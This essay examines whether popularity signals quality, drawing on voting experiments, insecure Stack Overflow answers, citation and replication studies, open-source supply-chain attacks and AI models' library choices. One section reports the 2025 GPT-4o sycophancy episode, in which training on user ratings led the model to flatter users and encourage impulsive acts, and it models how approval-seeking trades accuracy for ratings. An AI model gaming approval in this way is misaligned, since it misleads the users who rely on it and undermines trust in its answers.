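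Each developer still has a good reason to copy, because a library that two others have chosen is the better one 69% of the time, while a developer's own test is right 60% of the time. Later developers lose out because they never learn what the earlier ones' tests showed.

A cascade can also end quickly. Suppose someone publishes a more careful test that is right 80% of the time, and it favours B. Its likelihood ratio is 4, while the first two choices together have a ratio of only 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5). The next developer should therefore choose B, even if her own test favours A. In practice, people don't know that a count of 10,000 users reflects only two tests, so they may give it far too much weight. Real developers also write reviews and report bugs, which reveal more than their choices do.

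### Eight versions of the same music chart

Running history several times would show how much popularity depends on luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts approximated this with 48 songs by unknown bands. Their 14,000 participants could listen to the songs, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest belonged to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier members of the same world had downloaded each song.

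The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who saw no counts. Watts, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Popularity Is Random*, explains that the hits were bigger in the eight worlds but differed from one world to another. "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th for quality, but it came first in one world and 40th in another.

The blog post's title is an overstatement, though. A song in the top five for quality had a 50% chance of finishing in the top five of a given world, compared with about 10% for a song picked at random. On average, about half of the songs in a world's top five were also in the top five for quality. The best songs rarely finished at the bottom.

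In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts showed people a reversed ranking, with the least popular songs at the top. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) reports that this false popularity became real over time, although Salganik and Watts also found that the very best songs eventually recovered.

In an experiment on software, Hanson and Putler inflated the download counters of randomly chosen programs. People were more likely to download the programs whose counters had risen most. But the stars that Shen and Sood added to Python packages had no detectable effect on downloads, so the evidence that visible popularity attracts users is weaker for libraries than for songs.

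### The effect of one early vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested social influence on a working news site by giving randomly chosen comments a false first vote. According to their summary, quoted in Gwern's *LW anchoring experiment*, a false upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. After a false downvote, other users tended to correct the score.

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), Glenski and Weninger tried this on Reddit, a much larger site where votes also affect how high a post appears. Every two minutes for five months, a program selected the newest post and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, at random. Four days later it recorded the post's score, and the researchers subtracted any vote the program had added. They ran a similar experiment on comments.

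| Experiment | Items | Effect of one upvote | Effect of one downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik, Aral and Taylor | Comments on a smaller news site | +25% | Later voters corrected it |
| Glenski and Weninger | 93,019 Reddit posts | +11% | −5% |
| Glenski and Weninger | 96,486 Reddit comments | No clear increase | −37% |

The results for comments are almost opposite on the two sites, and nobody has a good explanation. A single vote can affect later ones, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the site.

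An early upvote raised the scores of Reddit posts by 11% on average, but the benefit was uneven. The median post finished with a score of 2 with or without the extra upvote, but posts that got it were 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. Suppose 1,000 posts average 40 votes each, and an early upvote helps two of them gain another 2,200 votes each. The average rises by 11%, although the other 998 posts gain nothing. A lucky start seems to matter mostly for the few posts that could become very popular, which are also the ones most people read.

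### Place on the page and the author's name

An upvote on Reddit raises the score readers see and moves the post up the page. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) tries to separate these effects on three Stack Exchange sites, which are question-and-answer sites about English, mathematics and computers. The sites normally put the answers with the most votes first and show each author's reputation score and badges.

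Quality can earn an answer both early and later votes, so a correlation between the two doesn't prove that the early votes caused the later ones. Dev and colleagues therefore needed what economists call an instrument, a variable that affects an answer's early votes but not its quality. They used the speed and order in which people answered, since the first answer can collect votes before other answers appear. If early answers are no better or worse than late ones, any extra votes they get later must come from their head start.

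With this method, the estimated effect of early votes was about half as large as in an ordinary regression. The rest of that regression's estimate probably reflected real differences in quality. But the estimated effect of position was up to 1.9 times as large as in the ordinary regression.

Author reputation mattered too. The instrument for reputation was the popularity of the questions an author had answered before, because even an average answer to a popular question can earn badges. The estimated effect of gold badges was 1.6 to 2.2 times as large as in an ordinary regression, while the reputation score had only a small effect. Gold badges mattered twice as much on the English site as on the mathematics site, perhaps because the quality of an answer about English is harder to judge objectively. If so, a well-known name should help an essay more than a mathematical proof.

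These estimates depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test. A fast answer may come from an expert who knew it already, or from someone who didn't bother to check. Dev and colleagues adjusted for the votes each answerer had received on earlier answers, but those votes are only a rough measure of expertise.

Other studies also suggest that exposure strongly affects popularity. Hogg and Lerman found that displayed votes affected an item's popularity about half as much as its position and content did. Gilbert found that Reddit users had overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone posted them. Another study found that most Reddit users don't read the articles they vote on, so many of their votes can't be judgements of an article's argument.

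A site could reduce the effect of position by shuffling its posts. Glenski and Weninger report that Lerman and Hogg found a random order gave the least biased ratings but could show people many uninteresting posts. Ordering posts by popularity gave inconsistent results, because small early differences in votes could change the outcome.

Gwern looked for social influence on LessWrong in 2012, after another member noticed that the first comment on many high-scoring posts began with "upvoted". After publishing a post, Gwern or another volunteer flipped a coin to decide whether to comment "Upvoted" or "Downvoted" from a second account, with a generic reason such as "not very interesting". They didn't cast a vote.

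A month later, the eight posts with a positive comment averaged 44 karma and the nine with a negative one averaged 21. Without one post that had 120 karma, the first average falls to 33. The difference was not statistically significant with that post (p = 0.11) or without it (p = 0.20), so the trial is compatible with a large effect or none. Readers responded more clearly to the comments themselves, downvoting the unsupported criticism much more than the unsupported praise.

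### How much information survives

In a study of Reddit and Hacker News, a site where mostly technical readers share links, Greg Stoddard found that scores partly reflect what people like, even though luck, position and reputation also affect votes. He estimated how many votes each article would have received if equal numbers of people had seen it, and actual popularity followed this estimate fairly well.

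This estimate is meant to remove the advantage of a large audience. Stoddard didn't know how many people had seen each article, so he inferred the number from a model of how votes arrived over time.

Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) point out in *GuessTheKarma* that this approach lacks an independent measure of preference, so it is hard to know how good the model's fit has to be. To get such a measure, they built an online game in which players saw two images from the same Reddit forum, without their scores, and chose the one they preferred. The game collected 20,674 choices on 400 pairs, about 50 per pair.

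Players preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of the pairs. That figure rose to nearly 90% when one image was in the top 5% of its forum and the other was in the bottom half, but it is less certain because few pairs were so unequal. Score differences within the top quarter were a poor guide to which image people preferred.

The 68% figure probably makes Reddit look somewhat worse than it is. Players strongly agreed about only a tenth of the pairs. If 26 people prefer one image and 24 prefer the other, a second group of 50 could easily reverse the result, and even a perfect scoring system would sometimes seem wrong. On the pairs where players agreed most, Reddit's scores matched the majority about 75% of the time.

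These findings are compatible with the planted-vote experiments. An average increase of 11% could change the order of two posts with 50 and 54 votes, but is tiny compared with the gap between 5 votes and 2,000. Karma and later reviews on LessWrong also agree only roughly. Small differences in popularity are mostly noise, but very large ones usually contain some information about what people like.

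The music and image experiments both use independent preference as the measure of quality, which is reasonable for songs and photographs. It is less suitable for essays, because people can like an essay that is wrong. Even without social influence, readers would tend to favor essays that agree with their beliefs (the belief-consistency effect).

### When AI models choose the library

Developers increasingly let AI models choose their libraries, and many of them use the same few models. If a million developers accept one model's choice, the library gains a million users from what is close to a single judgement.

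Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. They gave the models 525 Python tasks without naming a library and compared the answers with reference solutions. In up to 45% of the tasks where the models used NumPy, a very popular library for numerical work, the reference solution didn't use it.

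NumPy may still have been a sensible choice for some of those tasks, since a reference solution is only one way to solve a problem. The instructions also told the models to use an outside library, which could have encouraged them to add one they didn't need, although other wordings gave similar results. Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries, which Twist and colleagues found surprisingly few, but the reference solutions used only 34, so these counts don't show that the models chose from an unusually narrow range.

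A second test gives better evidence that the models prefer established libraries. Twist and colleagues asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each of five projects. For a web server, 88% of the answers used Flask, from 2010, and only 9% used FastAPI, a 2018 library that was gaining stars much faster. However, the researchers used star growth to identify overlooked alternatives, so the test shows that the models preferred older libraries to faster-growing ones, but not that the older libraries were worse.

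For most projects, the researchers also found no significant correlation between how a model ranked the libraries when asked which was best and how often it used them.

Popular technologies get better help from AI, and this new convenience may give developers a good reason to choose them. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming problems in nine languages, and tested coding assistants on larger projects. The models succeeded more often with mainstream languages and frameworks than with niche ones.

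AI agents have less influence over which libraries people use in established projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that five coding agents proposed to public projects and found that only 1.3% added a new dependency. The agents imported 3,988 different outside libraries, far more than in the earlier tests, but people had probably already chosen many of these for the projects. New projects are a better test of what an agent prefers because the agent has fewer earlier choices to follow.

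### From popular tools to custom code

The research firm Amplifying tests new projects by giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requests such as "add caching" that don't name a tool. It also sells private versions of these tests to companies that make developer tools, and advice on getting AI models to choose their products. The firm therefore benefits when those companies worry about AI's choices.

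For its first edition, Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, ran 2,430 requests on three Claude models and identified a main choice in 2,073 of the answers. In 12% of those, the agent wrote its own code instead of using an existing tool. In July 2026, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the test with newer models:

| Model | Custom code, all categories | Custom code, caching |
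|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 27% |
| Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 33% |
| Opus 4.8 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Fable 5 | 21.4% | 57% |

A cache stores results so that a program doesn't have to calculate or fetch them again. Sonnet 4.5 usually added Redis, a well-known tool for this. Fable 5 often wrote a small cache of its own, and in all 16 of these cases it named Redis as a possible later replacement.

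Custom code avoids the risks of a dependency, but it has no other users to find its bugs. Amplifying didn't compare the quality of the custom code with that of the tools it replaced. The totals include paid services as well as libraries, and they come from four small projects.

When the models chose an existing tool, they didn't always choose the most established one. In the first edition, none of the three models picked Redux, a widely used JavaScript library, as its main choice for managing a program's data. For database access in one JavaScript project, Fable 5 picked Drizzle 13 times and Prisma, an established competitor, once. So these models don't simply copy popularity, although their choices could still make one tool dominant. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model picks a tool because it is better or because it appeared more often in the training data.

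### The feedback loop through training data

Several researchers worry that AI will make popular libraries even more popular. Models learn from public code, which contains more examples of popular libraries, so they tend to add those libraries to new projects. These projects then become training data for later models, which strengthens the tendency.

The older models preferred well-known libraries in tests, and coding agents add libraries to real projects. Nobody has shown that libraries gain lasting popularity this way, or that code written by one generation of models strengthens the next generation's preferences. Twist and colleagues present the loop as a risk. Gu and colleagues leave open how much AI adds to the advantages popular technologies already had. The increase in Moment's downloads fits the prediction, but its maintainers can't confirm that AI agents caused it.

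Amplifying's results count against the simplest version of the prediction. The training data for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 runs to January 2026, five months later than for the other three models, and probably contains more AI-written code. If the loop were the main influence, these two models should have relied more on established tools, but they wrote more code of their own. However, five months is a short time, and changes in how Anthropic trains its models could have hidden a small effect. The newer models also chose some leading tools more often. GitHub Actions, which runs automated tests and builds, went from 94% of choices in its category to 100%.

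Developers may be able to avoid a model's defaults by changing its instructions. In *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, Lulla and Zhang (2026) plan to test this with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex by varying the instructions in a project's files, for example telling the agent to prefer existing libraries or to write its own code. They know of no earlier controlled experiment on what determines these choices.

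To test the loop directly, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on human-written code and the other on a mixture that also includes code from earlier models, and then give both the same tasks. If the loop exists, the second model should more often use the libraries that were most common in the earlier models' code.

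## What goes wrong when popularity stands in for correctness

People who trust a popular answer without checking it may never learn that it was wrong. Researchers later checked some popular answers, research findings and software, and found errors with different causes.

### Votes for code that works but isn't secure

On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions and vote on the answers, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, tested whether votes and acceptance help developers find secure code. They collected answers that used Java's security features, kept code that appeared at least twice in similar form, and labelled 8,690 pieces by hand using fixed rules. They classed code as insecure if, for example, it protected passwords with MD5, an old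 method that attackers can break.

Of the 1,429 answers that turned out to be about security, 644 (45%) were insecure.

| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 785 | 644 |
| Average score (votes for minus votes against) | 5 | 14 |
| Average reputation of the person answering | 18,654 | 14,678 |
| Share accepted | 38% | 37% |

The insecure answers had an average score almost three times that of the secure ones, but a few very popular answers can raise an average a lot. A test that compares the answers' ranks found no significant difference (p = 0.97). So there is little evidence that voters preferred insecure code, but their votes didn't distinguish it from secure code either. Neither did acceptance, which had a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1.

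A user's reputation was slightly better evidence that an answer was secure than the answer's score or accepted mark, but it was still weak evidence. About a third of the answers from "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 reputation points, were insecure, and Chen and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on reputation. They give two different counts of these answers, but by either count a secure answer was about 1.5 times as likely as an insecure one to come from a trusted user.

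The worst advice was about encrypted connections, with 70% of the answers insecure. Before a program sends private data to a server, it should check the server's certificate, which proves the server's identity. If the check fails, the program stops with an error. Many answers removed the error by making the program accept any certificate. A developer who tries this sees the program start working and so has a good reason to vote for the answer. Nothing on the screen shows that the program would now also send the data to an attacker posing as the server.

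Checking another answer wouldn't always have helped. The largest group of insecure code had 32 similar copies in different answers. One answer warned against using the code in a real product, six had a comment about the danger, and the other 25 had no warning. Some users also posted the same insecure code more than once, so a developer who saw it repeatedly might have been seeing one person's mistake.

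Votes also stay on an answer after its advice goes out of date. Older answers have had longer to collect votes, and the insecure answers were slightly older on average. In one discussion about encrypting text, the accepted answer from 2011 recommended an insecure method, and nobody posted a secure alternative until 2013.

Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six related studies with newer data, but not the study by Chen and colleagues. Four gave significantly different results, partly because people keep editing old answers. The two whose findings still held were both about Java cryptography, which is also the main subject of Chen and colleagues' study. In a repeated study of Python code, reputation still didn't predict which answers were insecure. The 45% figure describes duplicated code in answers posted up to 2017, so the share may be different now.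 There is no sign, however, that votes have become a better guide to security.

### Citations and findings that fail to replicate

Academic papers have citations instead of votes. A paper gains a citation whenever another paper refers to it, and universities use citation totals when they decide whom to promote. Researchers can test whether highly cited findings are more reliable by comparing citation counts with the results of replications, in which another team repeats the experiment.

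*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compares citation counts for 80 papers from leading journals in psychology, economics and general science. Between them, three large projects had repeated an experiment from each paper. A paper counted as replicated if the new experiment found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Half of the papers failed to replicate, and by the end of 2019 they had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year.

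The press release said that papers that fail to replicate are cited "153 times more". The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, pointed out that 153 is a difference in citations, not a multiple. In a larger version of the data, the average paper had 438 citations, so the gap is large but far less than 153-fold.

The failed replications also did little to change how other researchers cited these papers. In a sample of later citations, only 12% mentioned the failure. Experts who bet on the replication results in advance predicted fairly well which findings would fail. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy therefore wonder why journals published the doubtful findings, and suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting.

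An example shows how this could produce the gap. Suppose authors submit 400 papers, 100 for each combination of interesting or dull and reliable or unreliable. A journal rejects only the papers that are both dull and unreliable. Half of the interesting papers it publishes are unreliable, but all of the dull ones are reliable. If researchers mostly cite interesting papers, the published papers that fail to replicate will have more citations on average than those that replicate, even though interest and reliability were unrelated among the submitted papers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had no data on rejected papers, so they couldn't test their explanation.

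Papers that fail to replicate may not be cited more than papers that replicate. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022) reanalysed the data and never found that failed papers had more citations. With a model that treats each field separately, Raff found no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science, but in medicine and machine learning, papers that replicated had more citations.

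The first of Raff's two main criticisms is that the original statistical model assumes the variance of the citation counts equals their average, when it is over a thousand times larger. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used robust standard errors, which allow for extra variation, so this matters less than it seems to. But the sample is small and the standard deviation was about 710 citations, so a few famous papers could still create or remove a gap of 153.

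The second criticism is that the published data contain 139 papers, and Raff couldn't work out how to get from these to 80. The original paper seems to have used only those whose replications experts had bet on: 41 of the 100 in psychology, all 18 in economics and all 21 from general science journals. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy say that adding most of the other psychology papers gives similar results, but that psychology alone shows no significant gap.

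A single replication is also an uncertain test of a finding. Gelman objects to sorting papers into replicable and nonreplicable by whether one p-value crosses a threshold. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), thirteen ways of judging the same set of replications gave success rates from 29% to 75%.

Other studies mostly find no relationship. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (2022) covers 190 replicated studies, mostly in psychology, and finds that citations didn't predict which ones succeeded. It also checks about 45,000 psychology articles for statistical errors that changed whether a result was significant. Articles with such an error averaged slightly more citations (52 against 47), but the relationship disappeared after adjusting for the number of tests in each article, its year and other factors.

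Researchers seem to cite a paper only a little less after it fails to replicate. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers before and after a failed replication. They estimate that yearly citations were 14% lower afterwards than they would otherwise have been, and that the decline grew over time. General criticism of older psychology research could have caused some of the decline.

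The evidence that unreliable findings attract more citations is weak, but nothing suggests that a highly cited psychology finding is much more reliable than an obscure one. Researchers often cite a paper for its idea, or because other papers do, without testing its result, so a citation count doesn't measure how many times a finding has been confirmed.

### Many users and few maintainers

Software that millions of people use can have very few maintainers, though people often assume that someone must be looking after it. In 2014, OpenSSL helped secure a large share of the world's websites, but only one person worked on it full time, and it received about $2,000 a year in donations. Its Heartbleed flaw had been in released versions for two years before anyone reported it.

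XZ Utils, a set of tools for compressing files, is part of almost every version of Linux. One volunteer had maintained it for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years contributing useful work and became a second maintainer, then added a backdoor in early 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it after noticing that logging in to a test computer took about half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

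Wide use did help in the XZ case, since one user, Freund, happened to notice the delay within weeks. But he was investigating a performance problem, not reviewing the project's security. Having many users hadn't brought the volunteer more help with reviewing changes, and the attacker took advantage of that.

Even the most important projects often have few maintainers. In 2022 the Linux Foundation and researchers at Harvard published a census of the open-source libraries that companies use most. In 23% of the top projects they examined, a single developer wrote more than 80% of the code added in 2020. In 94%, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of it.

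These figures count new lines of code, so they leave out people who review changes or answer questions. A small, finished library may also need only one maintainer. Obscure projects may be no better off, since about half the projects in Roehm and colleagues' random sample had a single contributor. Popular libraries may well have more maintainers on average, but the number doesn't grow in proportion to their users.

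A library can also become dangerous even when its maintainers are as good as before. In August 2026, a worm called ChainDrop spread malicious code through npm. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported over 400 affected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported many more. The attackers took over GitHub accounts connected to popular libraries such as Keyv and Cacheable. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) described what was probably the same attack, in which one compromised account helped spread password-stealing software to hundreds of packages.

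The two billion installs a month reflected past trust in these packages and made them valuable to attackers. Researchers at the software company Databricks studied about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Legitimate packages that attackers had compromised made up 7% of these but more than 99% of the recorded downloads, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*. On average, a compromised package had over 1,300 times as many downloads as one of the others.

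A developer who installed only established packages would have avoided most of the 5,400 malicious packages but less than 1% of the exposure. The malicious packages that weren't established probably had few downloads partly because most developers already avoid packages they've never heard of. The rule still protects developers from obvious fakes, but they need other defences against a bad update to a package they already trust. A download also isn't necessarily an infection, because automated systems make many of the downloads.

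### When approval becomes the target

A common summary of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The sale of fake stars is an obvious example, but a measure can fail this way without any cheating.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to get as many thumbs-up ratings as possible. Its users are right 70% of the time. When a user is right and the chatbot agrees, it gets a thumbs-up 90% of the time. When a user is wrong, it gets a thumbs-up 70% of the time if it agrees and 60% of the time if it corrects them. These figures are invented, but the chatbot experiments found that people do tend to rate agreeable replies higher.

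Suppose a chatbot's users are right 70% of the time. They give a thumbs-up to 90% of replies that agree with them when they are right, 70% of replies that agree with them when they are wrong, and 60% of replies that correct them. A chatbot that always gives the correct answer gets a thumbs-up 81% of the time (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60%), and one that always agrees gets 84% (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70%). Training for approval therefore raises the ratings by three points and lowers accuracy from 100% to 70%. Ratings were related to correctness before training, since correct replies averaged 81% and wrong ones 70%, but agreeing with a mistaken user is an easy way to gain approval, so training encourages it.

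OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by having them write replies, scoring the replies with several reward signals, and making high-scoring replies more likely. In an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

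OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably made the problem worse. The company called this an early assessment and didn't report how much the ratings contributed on their own. It had also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, which sometimes makes flattery worse.

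The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped train the model. A model that has learned to please people will usually do well on a test of whether it pleases them. The testers' impressions were vague, but they came from a different source, so they could reveal a problem the ratings missed.

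OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT‑4o update four days after starting to release it. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release, and that concerns about a model's behaviour can stop a launch even when users like the model.

Citations can become a target too. If universities promote people whose papers are cited often, researchers have a reason to choose surprising topics over careful work. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* raises this concern and cites a computer model in which such rewards cause poor research methods to spread. The effect on any one promotion may be small but could add up over many years of hiring.

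### Treating popular code as typical code

Popularity can also mislead people who never use it to judge quality. Researchers who study software need a list of projects, and GitHub makes it easy to get the ones with the most stars. Choosing those projects avoids student exercises and abandoned experiments, but the results may not apply to ordinary code.

Zhang, Wen and Tempero (2026), in *The Influence of Code Smells in Efferent Neighbors on Class Stability*, examined a year of changes to 152 of the most-starred Java projects. A class is a unit of code, and a code smell is a sign that the code's design may be poor. They found that smells in the classes a given class depends on can reveal a risk of extra changes that its own smells don't. They therefore recommend that maintainers also check for smells in the classes their class depends on.

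That advice may be good for all Java projects, but evidence from 152 famous ones isn't enough to show that. A project with thousands of stars is more likely to have several people reviewing each change, and they may notice problems that a lone developer would miss. The same signs of poor design could therefore have a larger effect in ordinary projects, or a smaller one if their code rarely changes.

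Simple percentages from popular projects are even less likely to apply to other projects. Suppose 80% of the 1,000 most popular projects have tests, but only 10% of the other 99,000 do. A study of the popular ones would report that 80% of projects have tests, when the figure for all 100,000 is about 11%. Some of the best evidence on libraries has this limitation. Mujahid and colleagues studied only npm packages with more than 100 dependents, and Wyss and colleagues studied only those with more than 100,000 weekly downloads.

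When security funders choose which projects to audit based on popularity, the audits add to the number of reported flaws in popular projects. A funder that later gives money to the projects with the most reported flaws may therefore fund the popular ones again.

Choosing popular projects is reasonable when studying how much harm a flaw could do, because a flaw in a widely used library affects more people. The census of open-source software is useful for this reason. But stars are a poor measure of how many people use a project, so such a study should choose projects by use instead. It also shouldn't present its results as a description of software in general.

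### When a weak signal is good enough

Relying on popularity can still be sensible, because checking takes time and many mistakes are cheap to undo. A developer should check a library when this is true:

chance of a bad library × share of bad libraries the check catches × cost of a bad library > cost of the check

In the invented example near the start, 40% of popular libraries were bad, compared with 50% of all libraries. Suppose a check takes four hours and catches half of the bad ones. If the developer is writing a small script and could replace a bad library in one hour, checking a popular library saves an average of 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, so the check isn't worth doing. Choosing a popular library instead of a random one takes a few seconds and saves an average of six minutes (10% of an hour), so even this weak signal is worth using.

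If the developer is building a payment system, where a bad library would require 200 hours of repairs, the same check saves an average of 40 hours. With these figures, checking becomes worthwhile once a bad library would require more than 20 hours of repairs. If an AI tool could do an equally good check with 15 minutes of the developer's time, that threshold would fall to 75 minutes.

The calculation leaves out harm to other people. If the payment system leaks customers' card details, repairing the code won't make them secret again. A developer who counts only their own hours will check too little, especially when the customers never learn which library caused the leak.

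Someone who wants an interesting essay about the four-day working week loses little by picking the one with 400 votes. But a manager who is about to rewrite 200 employment contracts should read the studies the essay cites, or ask someone who can judge them.

Skipping a check can make sense for each person but still waste time overall. If 10,000 developers use the same library in small scripts, and a four-hour check would save each of them only 12 minutes, none of them should do it alone. But one shared check would save them 2,000 hours in total.

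Popularity is more useful for deciding what to check first. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* models scientists who are more likely to repeat a study the more citations it has. Nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations in their first three years, so under this approach, many studies that few people rely on would go unchecked. In practice, even important studies often go unreplicated. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* looked for replications of 89 highly cited medical studies and found suitable ones for only 24.
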